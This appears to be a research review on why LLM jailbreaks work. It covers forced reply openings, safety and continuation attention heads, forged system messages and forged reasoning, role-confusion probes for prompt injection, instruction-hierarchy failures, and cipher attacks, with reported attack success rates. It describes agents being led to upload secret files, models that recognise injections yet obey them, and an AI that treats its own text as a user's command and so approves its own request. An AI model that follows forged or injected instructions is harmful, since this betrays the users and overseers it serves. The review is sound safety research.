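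The probe may also be detecting more than harm. Kwon calls the token where the probe is applied "the decision point", and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states just before the reply correlate more with whether the model will refuse than with the request's content. But the score doesn't only predict refusal. The same Qwen model refused 59% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, yet their average score was only 0.23. A bigger weakness is that the probe depends on phrasing. Its average score fell to 0.49 on harmful requests from a different dataset.

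### Where the opening takes hold

A forced opening can't change the request, so it has to act on the tokens of the reply. Kwon tested which of these tokens matter by adding the probe's harm direction to the hidden states at different points across the four tokens of the opening and the next 18 that the model wrote.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Start of the reply only | 9% |
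| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| Whole stretch, at half strength | 0% |

Adding the signal to the first half restored as much refusal as adding it everywhere, and the second half made little difference. Adding it at half strength failed, which suggests that each position needs a minimum amount of signal and that adding a weaker signal to more tokens doesn't compensate.

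The first half included the forced opening. When Kwon added the signal only to tokens that the model had written itself, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases, so the signal has to be added to the opening itself. Extending it over the next few tokens strengthens the effect. The same method restored 86% of refusals after a one-word opening, but only 6% to 12% after a long one that promised detailed instructions.

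Part of the recovery had nothing to do with harm. In a related run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, but 24 random directions of the same length also restored 14% on average. The random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so comparing the harm direction with just one of them could have been very misleading.

In another of Kwon's experiments, replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the reply brought refusal back to 100%, whether the replacement was the average state from harmful prompts or from harmless ones. The harmless average, used as a control, can't have restored a missing harm signal, so the 100% doesn't prove that the opening works by erasing that signal. Evidently any large enough disruption stopped the model from continuing as it had been, and it fell back on refusing.

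In a more careful transplant, Kwon averaged the hidden states from early in the reply, separately for refusals and compliant replies, and subtracted the compliant average from the refusal average. Adding this difference to the start of attacked replies, on requests not used in the calculation, raised refusal to 74%. A random direction of the same length, used as a control, restored no refusals. On harmless requests with the same forced opening, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%. The early part of the reply therefore carries a state that can determine whether the model refuses or complies, and that state contains more than the harm direction.

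### The same dependence without safety training

These experiments show where the opening acts, but not whether it suppresses refusal or simply gives the model something else to write. To find out, Kwon blocked the reply's access to the opening. When a model writes a token, its attention heads give each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Kwon changed the weight on each token of the opening:

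new weight = old weight × (1 − λ)

and then rescaled all the weights so that they again added up to 1. Setting λ to 1 blocks the opening completely. The opening normally received about 8% of the attention, so setting λ to 0.5 would leave it with about 4%, and this half measure had no effect.

When Kwon fully blocked attention to the opening for the first nine tokens of the reply, the smallest Qwen chat model's refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon blocked other parts of the prompt that had received the same total attention, and refusal stayed at about 1%. Blocking the opening only later in the reply had no effect. The method can't change the first token of the reply, which comes directly from the hidden state at the end of the opening, so it tests only how the opening continues to influence the reply after that token.

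Kwon then repeated the test on base models. These models rarely refuse in this setting, so the table compares how often the replies contained harmful content.

| Model | Forced opening, no blocking | Opening blocked early | Equal attention elsewhere blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 16% | 0% | 23% |
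| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the opening in much the same way as the chat models. They had no safety-trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so its effect must come mostly from ordinary text continuation, in which a model that has started writing a set of instructions keeps going. Anthropic traced an example of a similar effect, in which a model finished its sentence before refusing.

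This result supports one half of the explanation by Wei and colleagues. If pretraining makes refusals unlikely after agreeable words, a model with only pretraining should already show the effect, and it does. But the result counts against the way attackers usually picture the explanation, as one drive overpowering another. That picture suggests that the opening actively suppresses refusal, and Kwon could explain most of the effect without such suppression.

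Safety training did leave a small trace. Blocking the opening made the model less likely to continue with its compliant answer, and Kwon measured how much of the lost probability went to words that begin a refusal:

share = (rise in probability of refusal words) / (fall in probability of continuing)

In the chat model, the probability of continuing fell by 5.6 percentage points, and about 1.3 of those points went to refusal words, a share of 0.24. In the base model, the share was 0.03. The chat model's shift toward refusal words could be a suppressed refusal returning, or it could be what a chat model tends to write when it can no longer continue coherently. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

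When Kwon blocked the opening in the base model, almost none of the freed probability went to refusal. This suggests that the opening had not been suppressing a hidden refusal, even though Yu and colleagues found that base models can refuse some harmful requests.

In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking the opening removed the harmful content but did not make refusals more common. So blocking the opening reliably stops the harmful continuation, but what replaces it depends on the model.

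Larger models may respond to forced openings in a way that these small ones can't. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a test on the chat and base versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the model to pick a topic to write about, for example a food, then forced an opening about a particular one. The chat model was less certain of its next words than when the user had asked for that food directly, while the base model was more certain. Chat models were also more certain when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, and this effect was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Training after pretraining thus seems to make large models sensitive to an opening they wouldn't have chosen. All the topics were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether this sensitivity helps a model refuse, but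 it is a reason not to assume that Kwon's account holds at every size.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for opposing parts. The researchers placed a phrase that starts an answer either inside the user's message or just after the marker that ends it, where the model's reply should begin. The words were the same in both prompts, but the two models tested, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, gave harmful answers far more often when the phrase came after the marker.

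To find out which attention heads were responsible, the researchers used path patching, which copies the output of one component from one run of the model into another. They ran a model on the version it refused and on the version that worked as a jailbreak, swapped one head's output between the runs, and calculated

effect = D(refusing run, jailbreak run) − D(refusing run, patched run)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions for the next token. Suppose the jailbreak moves the predictions 5 units away from those of the refusing run. If restoring one head's normal output reduces the distance to 4, that head has an effect of 1. Most heads had very little effect, and a small number in the middle and later layers stood out.

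Deng and colleagues describe this step as copying each head's output from the jailbreak run into the refusing run, but their scoring formula makes sense only if the copying goes the other way. Under the procedure they describe, a head that did nothing would leave the refusing run unchanged and so receive the highest possible score. The later results don't depend on the direction of copying, because the researchers tested the selected heads again by switching them off.

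The researchers used that second test to name the heads, calling a head a safety head if attack success rose when it was off and a continuation head if attack success fell. They then multiplied the heads' outputs by 5 to see whether this had the opposite effect. The table shows attack success in Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4, on three test sets with three heads changed at a time.

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
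|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Turning off the two kinds of head has opposite effects, while turning off random heads makes almost no difference. But the experiment doesn't fully support the heads' names. A "continuation head" is a head whose removal makes this jailbreak less successful. Nobody checked whether these heads help the model continue ordinary text, or whether they do the same thing in the base model. Without those checks, the experiment doesn't show that they produce the drive to continue that the theory describes.

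The effect of removing them was also modest. With three continuation heads switched off, attacks succeeded 70% to 77% as often as before. If the forced opening worked mainly through these heads, switching them off should have restored most of the refusals. Amplifying them fivefold had a much bigger effect, but this may push the model into states that it never reaches by itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its tests of other jailbreaks, multiplying the output of selected heads by 0.5 to 2 changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently, although switching the heads off completely had a clear effect.

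"Safety heads" seem to do different things in Llama and Qwen, so if objectives do compete, the competition would involve different mechanisms in the two models. Deng and colleagues gave both models a version of the reply inversion test, in which the correct response to a harmful request is "Yes, this is harmful". Llama identified 89% of harmful requests normally, 51.5% with its safety heads off and 96.2% with them amplified, so these heads apparently help it recognise harm. Amplifying Qwen's safety heads lowered its figure from 97.1% to 44.6%, as one would expect if they pushed the model towards saying no whatever the question.

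The researchers also turned the opposition into a defence. At each step, they ran the model normally, with its safety heads amplified, and with its continuation heads amplified, then combined the scores for each possible next token:

combined score = normal score + α × (score with safety heads amplified − score with continuation heads amplified)

On MaliciousInstruct, this cut attack success from 58% to 10% in Llama and from 68% to 7% in Qwen. Applying the same formula to random heads lowered the rates only to 53% and 67%. This difference is the study's best evidence that the chosen heads are specifically connected to the jailbreak. However, Qwen's score on an instruction-following test dropped from 72.5% to 61.6%, and the researchers didn't report how often the defended models refused harmless requests.

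All of these success rates come from replies of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. Deng and colleagues chose this limit because models usually start to refuse or comply early. A reply this short can show whether a model has started to comply, but the model could still refuse later, and so few words can hardly contain much usable help. Both models are also old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024.

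Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a different division among attention heads when they compared plain requests with several other kinds of jailbreak in Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. Some heads in the early layers normally contributed to refusal but became inactive under attack, while others in the middle layers stayed active even when the attack succeeded. Suppressing eight of the early heads, with no jailbreak in the prompt, raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to over 95%.

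So refusal can fail because some of its own inputs weaken, even without a stronger competing objective. The active middle heads fit the idea that part of the refusal signal survives a successful jailbreak. But the researchers kept only cases in which the model had refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 from about 10,000 attack attempts. The results therefore describe the rare attacks that worked, and the researchers say that attacks may also succeed without suppressing the early heads.

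### Competing components and competing objectives

Wei and colleagues used "competing objectives" to mean that the aims of training conflict, and they thought the weakness could be "traced down to the level of data and training". Opposing heads are observed in a finished model as it writes a reply, so they don't establish that the aims of its training conflict.

Suppose pretraining gives a model an attention head that carries the topic of a text from sentence to sentence, which helps with recipes, legal letters and nearly everything else. If an attacker forces the model to begin a harmful answer, the same head will help it continue, and researchers will find that switching the head off makes the attack less successful. But safety training may never have reduced that head's influence, because the training examples never included a harmful answer that had already begun. The head and the refusal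 then oppose each other only in a situation the developers didn't train for.

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) found that the components most important to a jailbreak attended to the system prompt, the user's request and the jailbreak text at the same time, and took this as support for competing objectives. But a component that only combined information from the whole prompt would also attend to all three, so this attention pattern can't distinguish between the two explanations.

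Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an account of training that doesn't require a conflict between objectives. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then gave two Llama base models the beginnings of these replies. For both kinds of reply, the models' confidence in the next token rose sharply after the first few tokens and then stayed high.

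This affects what safety training can teach. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example raises the model's score for the correct next token in proportion to

1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Training therefore works mostly on the opening words, which would help explain the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. Lyu and colleagues prove a more general result along these lines, on the assumption that the model's confidence approaches certainty. In their measurements, it levelled off at around 0.5, where the push is still half its maximum, so the effect should be weaker in practice than in the proof.

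On this account, a forced opening succeeds because safety training left the model's predictions for the later words of a reply almost the same as they were after pretraining, not because the aims of training conflict.

Researchers can test for a clash directly, by comparing the changes that two training objectives would make to the same parameters. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) does this for each attention head with the measure

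conflict = (1 − cos(s, u)) / 2

where s is the gradient for refusing harmful requests, u is the gradient for general ability, and cos is their cosine similarity. The measure is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are exactly opposed. As the title indicates, conflict between the two isn't uniform across the model.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) confirms that such conflicts occur, reporting that the gradients for safety and for a user's own task pointed in opposing directions in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. But conflict doesn't seem to be necessary for safety to fail. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples, and its attack success rate rose from 0% to 83%. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety avoided most of the conflict and reduced the damage, but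 the rate still rose to 54%.

These gradient studies examine the effects of further training, so they bear only indirectly on why a forced opening defeats an unaltered model. To explain that, researchers would need to show that models whose safety training involved more conflict are easier to attack in this way. Until they do, competing objectives remains a plausible account of how training creates the weakness, and the gap in training that Lyu and colleagues describe is a serious alternative. There is stronger evidence that some components of the finished model favour the harmful continuation and others resist it, at least in two older models. To connect these components' behaviour to training, Kwon suggests giving copies of one base model shallower or deeper safety training and then repeating the attention-blocking test on each.

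## Forged messages and role confusion

An attacker who can't write in the model's turn can still write text that looks as if it came from there or from another source. In the 2025 agent contest, forged system messages and imitated reasoning were among the most common strategies, and many prompt injections read like a command from the user. Attackers often say that the model believes whoever sounds authoritative.

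Roles should prevent this, because developers train models to give system messages priority over user messages and to treat tool outputs, such as web pages, as information and not as instructions. Researchers call this order of trust the instruction hierarchy. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that a model also has to trust its own reasoning, since reasoning would be useless if the model didn't act on its conclusions. In a plain-language write-up, Ye and colleagues explain that hosted services normally stop users from adding role labels. If someone types the characters of a label, the model receives ordinary text instead of the special token. Attackers therefore have to imitate how a role sounds or claim to be that role.

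A forged message misrepresents who wrote part of the input. Unlike a persona prompt, it does not instruct the model to behave as someone else.

The contest couldn't show whether models mistake the source of a forged message or recognise the forgery and obey anyway, so researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and tested them on six OpenAI models, two open and four closed. Another language model wrote each forgery to match the target model's usual reasoning style and to conclude that the request was allowed. The models gave harmful answers to 0% to 4% of the plain requests. With forged reasoning, the rate was 17% to 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

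The forgeries also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command alone worked at most 2% of the time, except in gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% in every model.

To test whether the models were evaluating the forged argument, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the user wearing a green shirt. The absurd ones worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. If the models had treated the passage as an outsider's argument, the absurd version should have worked much less often. But the forgery comes just before the model's turn, so the model's real reasoning might just continue from it, much as Kwon found with forced openings. That could happen even if the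 model didn't mistake who wrote the passage.

Ye and colleagues also had the forgeries rewritten in ordinary language with the argument unchanged, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. The wording therefore matters, but the rewriting instructions also asked for less repetition and fewer unusual terms, so the new versions may have been less emphatic as well as less like the model's reasoning. To link the drop to perceived role, the researchers had to measure which role the model perceived the text as having.

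### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues trained probes to estimate which role a model assigns to each token. User messages tend to sound like questions and reasoning like notes, so a probe trained on real conversations could score well by recognising the writing style, without detecting any effect of the role label.

They avoided this by putting each of 250 passages of ordinary web text under all five role labels. Because the words are the same in every version, the probe can't use style to tell the versions apart and has to rely on how the label changes the hidden states. They also added random filler so that a passage's position wouldn't reveal its role.

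For a token with hidden state h, the probe calculates a score for each role r and converts the scores into probabilities:

s(r) = w(r) · h + b(r)

P(r) = exp(s(r)) / (sum of exp(s) over all the roles)

The weights w and b come from training. If a token scores 3 for reasoning, 1 for user and 0 for each of the other three roles, the probe gives reasoning a probability of 78% and user 11%. The probabilities for the five roles always add up to 100%, even for text that doesn't resemble any of them.

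The researchers first applied the probes to a conversation about gardening between a user and gpt-oss-20b. In the passages containing the model's reasoning, the average reading for reasoning was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text. Even with the user labels, the same passages had a user reading of only 2%.

They then took user messages from 200 conversations and compared the readings under user and tool labels in four open models.

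| Model | User reading, labelled user | User reading, labelled tool | Tool reading, labelled tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The labels have some influence on the readings but don't determine them. If they did, the second column would be close to zero. The user reading fell by 3 to 12 percentage points under the tool label, and Ye and colleagues describe the labels as "weak offsets" to style.

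Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent style and labels as the same signal, which goes a little further than their measurements. They acknowledge in a footnote that the signals are the same only in that they overlap along the direction the probe reads. Suppose, for example, that hidden states had only two numbers, and a reasoning label shifted them by (2, 0) while reasoning-like style shifted them by (5, 10). A probe trained on labels alone would read only the first number, so it would score imitated reasoning higher than labelled reasoning. Later layers could still use the second number to distinguish the two.

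### Does perceived role predict success?

If role confusion makes these attacks work, text with a stronger false reading should succeed more often. In gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries had an average reasoning reading of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 original and reworded forgeries by this reading. The attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

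Half of these forgeries had been reworded, so the trend may mostly reflect the difference between original and reworded forgeries. If rewording lowers both the reading and the success rate, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The researchers also changed one aspect of style at a time, which gives a more gradual comparison.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning reading | Attack success |
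|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns changed | 75% | 58% |
| One typical phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Sentence structure made ordinary | 42% | 26% |
| Fully reworded | 20% | 10% |

The values in the two columns fall together, as the theory predicts. Ye and colleagues attribute these figures to gpt-oss-20b, but the first and last success rates match the averages for all six models, and gpt-oss-20b alone exceeded 80% in the main test. The individual rows are therefore best treated as approximate.

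In a second experiment, the researchers hid a command in web pages and, instead of rewording it, varied the text around it. They used 212 framings, some of which claimed that the command came from the user or from a tool. They measured the user reading on the command alone. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user readings to 70% in the group with the highest.

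Framings that claim to come from the user might be more effective for some other reason, so the researchers also fitted a regression that controls for the claimed role:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × U + 0.84 (if the framing claims to be the user) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool)

Here p is the chance of success and U is the user reading, from 0 to 1. For text framed as the assistant's, the predicted success rate is 17% when U is 0.1 and 81% when U is 0.6. This is the paper's best evidence that the reading helps predict success beyond what the claimed role predicts. The evidence is only correlational, because a change in formatting could separately affect both the reading and whether the model complies.

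Both analyses used gpt-oss-20b, which may not be typical. Ye and colleagues write that a linear probe can separate its roles especially easily, and that many other models do not separate reasoning as clearly. Four of the six models they attacked with forged reasoning are closed, so nobody has measured perceived roles in them, and role confusion is only an inferred explanation for the results on those four.

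Tests by other researchers give partial support. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the probes to Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B and tested how well the system reading separated 2,000 prompt injections from 1,000 harmless inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.82 in Qwen and 0.80 in Gemma for successful attacks, but 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. So successful injections looked more like privileged text than failed ones. A measure of how far attention had moved away from the user's instruction was better at detecting successful attacks, scoring 0.95 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. This is unsurprising, since a model has to attend to an injected command to carry it out.

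Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, reported results that fit the theory less well. In gpt-oss-20b, injected commands looked *more* like tool output than the legitimate text beside them in 96% of samples. Injections with higher user readings still succeeded more often, but in a Qwen3 30B reasoning model, the user reading didn't predict success.

Russinovich also tested whether models obey whoever claims the most authority, using injections that claimed four different levels of it. gpt-oss-20b obeyed more often as the claims became stronger, but Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air obeyed most often at a level below the top. When an injection tried to change a detail of a legitimate tool call and explicitly claimed to override earlier instructions, Gemma complied in none of 72 attempts. Some models may have learned to treat such claims as suspicious.

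### Changing the role representation directly

Ye and colleagues changed only the text, and changing the text can affect many things inside a model at once. Other researchers have changed the hidden states directly, with mixed results.

Russinovich pushed the hidden states of tool outputs away from the user role and towards the tool role. This changed attack success in gpt-oss-20b but not in the Qwen3 model. Using a different direction, calculated from injections that a model had followed and ones it had resisted, changed attack success in both. Defences built mainly on directions of this second kind reduced attack success in five open models from 21–100% to 0–17%. So the role representation seems to help cause gpt-oss-20b to obey injections, but in the Qwen3 model it is at most a sign of some other cause.

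*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied a slightly different kind of role by testing whether a model represents a command as something to carry out or as material to process, such as a command in a note that the user wants summarised. Probes distinguished these cases in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B even when quotation marks and other formatting were misleading, with scores of about 0.92. The models evidently represent, to some extent, whether a command is meant to be carried out.

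The researchers then ran Qwen on pairs of prompts that called for different tools and copied only the part of the hidden state that lies along the role direction:

h′ = h + ((h₂ − h) · d) d

Here h is the original state, h₂ is the state from the other prompt, and d is the role direction, scaled to length 1. In the later layers, copying only the component along d switched the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything except that component switched it in only 4% to 7%.

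Both prompts in each pair were ordinary user requests, one about the weather and one for a calculation. They had the same role, so a direction that represented only role shouldn't have distinguished them. The direction must also carry information about what the model is about to do, so these numbers are weaker evidence that role controls behaviour than they appear.

Editing hidden states along the same role direction made little difference to realistic attacks. Yu and colleagues tested this on injected workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, and attack success in Qwen stayed near its usual 34.6%. Editing along a direction calculated from hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%. In Llama, attack success was 32.5% without an edit, 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the direction calculated from attack runs. These results don't rule out role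 confusion, because a direction calculated from simple prompts may not match how the model represents roles in a long task.

A model's trust in a source may be a better target than its perception of who the source is. *TrustMI* (2026) describes a method for adjusting how much a model trusts its user. Lowering trust in both the user and tool outputs reduced injection success in all six models tested. Lowering trust in the user alone didn't help, and it raised attack success in Qwen3.5 9B from 14.3% to 21.2%, possibly because the model relied more on the tool outputs. Perceived role could be one of several things that determine trust.

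### Recognising roles or remembering attacks

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist an injection. With role perception, the model recognises that a command came from a web page and ignores it, however the attacker words it. With attack memorization, the model recognises a kind of attack from its training, so a new wording may get through. They argue that current models rely on memorization, because probe readings follow a text's style when its style and label conflict, and because models that score almost perfectly on fixed tests still fail against people who keep adapting their attacks.

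The choice is less strict than they suggest, because an agent could resist a command without identifying its role or having seen a similar attack. An agent asked to summarise a page, for example, could refuse to upload a secret file because uploading has nothing to do with its task. The gap between fixed tests and human attackers may also exist because a model that perceives roles correctly could still be talked into ignoring them.

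Later changes in the models are consistent with the memorization account but don't prove it. By June 2026, according to Ye and colleagues, leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. They still seemed to be relying on style, detecting that the passage didn't sound like their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues worry that this teaches models to discount their real reasoning as well, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model will do. Outsiders can't probe these models to check, but researchers could train an open model to resist forgeries and then see whether the role readings of forged text had changed.

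Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. The write-up describes cases in which Claude wrote something that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real instruction. An agent that needs permission before it acts could effectively approve its own request this way.

Security writers took the findings seriously but described them differently. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, read the paper as confirming that models can't separate privileged text from untrusted text. Schneier (2026) was more cautious in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, writing that models learn to recognise the style of each role "and not just the tags". Schneier's summary fits the evidence better because the tags clearly affect behaviour in some models.

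### When models get the order of trust wrong

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured that effect with 41 pairs of harmless instructions that a model can't follow together, such as answering in plain prose and answering in a data format. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then compared the result with a version that had both in the user message:

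authority effect = (rate of following the system instruction) − (rate of following the first instruction when both are in the user message)

The effect was +0.45 in Gemma 4 31B and +0.20 in gpt-oss-20b, so these models gave the system message extra weight. It was close to zero in two of the eight models and negative in three. Llama 3.1 8B, at −0.29, was *less* likely to follow an instruction when it was in the system message. If Llama couldn't distinguish the two roles, moving the instruction should have made little difference, so it seems to have distinguished them but ranked them in the wrong order.

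Position might account for some of these effects, because system messages come first. Ye and colleagues removed the labels from conversations in gpt-oss-20b and inserted a correctly labelled system message at the hundredth token. That message had a system reading of only 5%, while unlabelled text near the beginning approached 100%. In a separate test with 160 conflicting pairs of instructions, the balance of system and user readings predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with a score of 0.74 compared with 0.59 for prompt length. Perceived role therefore helps explain ordinary failures of the hierarchy, but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

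A probe of Llama's hidden states just before the reply also predicted with 97% accuracy which of the conflicting instructions the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80%. The probe's high accuracy is expected, since the model's answer may already be determined by then. Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the rate at which Llama followed the system message from 13% to 53% by shifting its hidden states along an average of four probe directions. Shifting them along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate only to 16%, another case in which a direction that predicted the model's behavior well did little to change it.

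Researchers study models' written reasoning to find the step at which the instruction hierarchy fails. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts the failures into three kinds. A model can overlook or misstate an instruction, it can misjudge which instruction takes priority (for example, by attributing one to the wrong source), or it can reason correctly and then not act on its conclusion. Only the second kind includes role confusion as Ye and colleagues describe it.

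*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) applies similar categories to nine models. In eight of them, the most common failure was not acting on a correct conclusion. In Qwen3.5 9B, this made up 81% of about 7,500 failures, and wrong priorities made up 12%. In the exception, Gemma 4 12B, 54% of failures came from not identifying the instructions properly. The researchers counted a reply as correct only if it matched the target exactly, so some failures may be mistakes in doing the task. The written reasoning may also leave out what drove the reply.

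Earlier behavioural tests are harder to interpret. *IHEval* (2025) found that most errors came from models treating the lower-priority instruction as their main task. The models may have misidentified the instruction's source, or identified it correctly and followed it anyway. In *Control Illusion* (2025), models acknowledged a conflict between instructions in at most about 20% of cases, so their replies rarely showed whether they had detected it.

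The evidence is clearer that some models recognise an injection and act on it anyway. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3 8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model's own output mentioned the risk, but the model took no protective action. Better perception of roles probably wouldn't have helped in those cases, because the model had already identified the risk.

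## Ciphers, encodings and rare languages

Attackers can also disguise the request instead of its source. They write it in a cipher, in a standard encoding such as Base64, as computer code, or in a language that rarely appears in training data. Their usual explanation, that the disguise gets the request past the safeguards, can mean several things.

| Claim | What hidden states should show |
|---|---|
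| The model doesn't recognise that the request is harmful. | The model reads the text well enough to answer it, but its harm signal is weak. |
| The model recognises the harm, but its refusal training doesn't reach this kind of text. | The harm signal is about as strong as for a plain request, and the refusal signal is weak. |
| Only an outside filter is fooled. | The harm signal is missing from the filter's hidden states but present in the model's. |

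Mismatched generalization is the idea that a model can process kinds of text that its safety training didn't cover. This fits either of the claims about the model itself. Safety training might not teach the model to detect harm in an encoded request, or the model might detect the harm but not connect it to refusing.

Some reported jailbreaks may also come from models that couldn't read the text. Such a model doesn't recognize a harmful request, so it doesn't refuse, but it can't give a useful answer either. A judge that counts every reply without a refusal as a success will still record a jailbreak.

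### Recognising harm in encoded text

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested a model on the same encoded text before and after the model had learned to read it. They trained a probe on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful and harmless conversations in plain text. They then encoded test conversations with five ciphers, which replaced letters, reordered them or turned them into numbers, and applied the probe without retraining it.

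They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score that Mishra and colleagues used for harm detectors. They give it as a percentage, so random guessing would score 50%. Suppose a probe gives three harmful examples scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

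The probe scored about 60% on the ciphers when the model couldn't decode them. After He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the ciphers, the score rose to 98.85%, close to the 99.90% on plain text. Only the model changed, so the length and layout of the encoded text can't explain the rise. In this model, the harm signal seems to have come with the ability to decode, which counts against the idea that a model could read a cipher fluently without detecting the harm.

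But the probe scored whole conversations, including the replies, so the result doesn't show that the model recognised the harm before it began to answer. In several of the test sets, the harmful and harmless examples came from different sources, so the probe may have partly detected topic or style. The experiment didn't measure refusal, so it can't show whether a model that recognises harm in a cipher also refuses.

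### When the model can't read the disguise

Without such training, open models often fail to decode even simple encodings. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that none of the models they tested could decode ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Llama couldn't decode Base64 either, and Base64 had only a limited effect on two Qwen models. Their judge gives high scores only to specific and relevant answers, so a confused reply doesn't count as a success.

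*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models keep refusing harmful requests in made-up ciphers up to a level of difficulty that varies by model. Safety training presumably included none of these ciphers, so refusal can't depend only on whether that training covered the form a request takes. Text in an easy cipher may be similar enough to ordinary text for the model's usual refusals to carry over. Harder decoding may also leave the model with a weaker representation of what the request means.

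### A jailbreak traced step by step

A model can write out a hidden word correctly without understanding the request. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced an example of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contained a puzzle whose answer was "bomb" and a request to solve it and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

The researchers built attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contributed to an output token and how those features affected one another. When a request was written plainly, features for bombs and features for making things together activated features for dangerous requests, which led to a refusal.

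With the puzzle, the model worked out the parts of the word separately. Each part made some of the letters more likely in the output, but the model never combined them internally into the idea of a bomb. It put the word together only by writing it out, so the correct solution doesn't show that it had understood the word beforehand. Until then, the model had no representation of a dangerous request that could trigger a refusal.

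Writing the word "bomb" didn't trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests or refusal became active, but they reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model hadn't connected the word in its own reply with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they took a feature for *making* a bomb and switched it on at that token, at ten times the level it later reached by itself. This activated the features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse at once. Switching on features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

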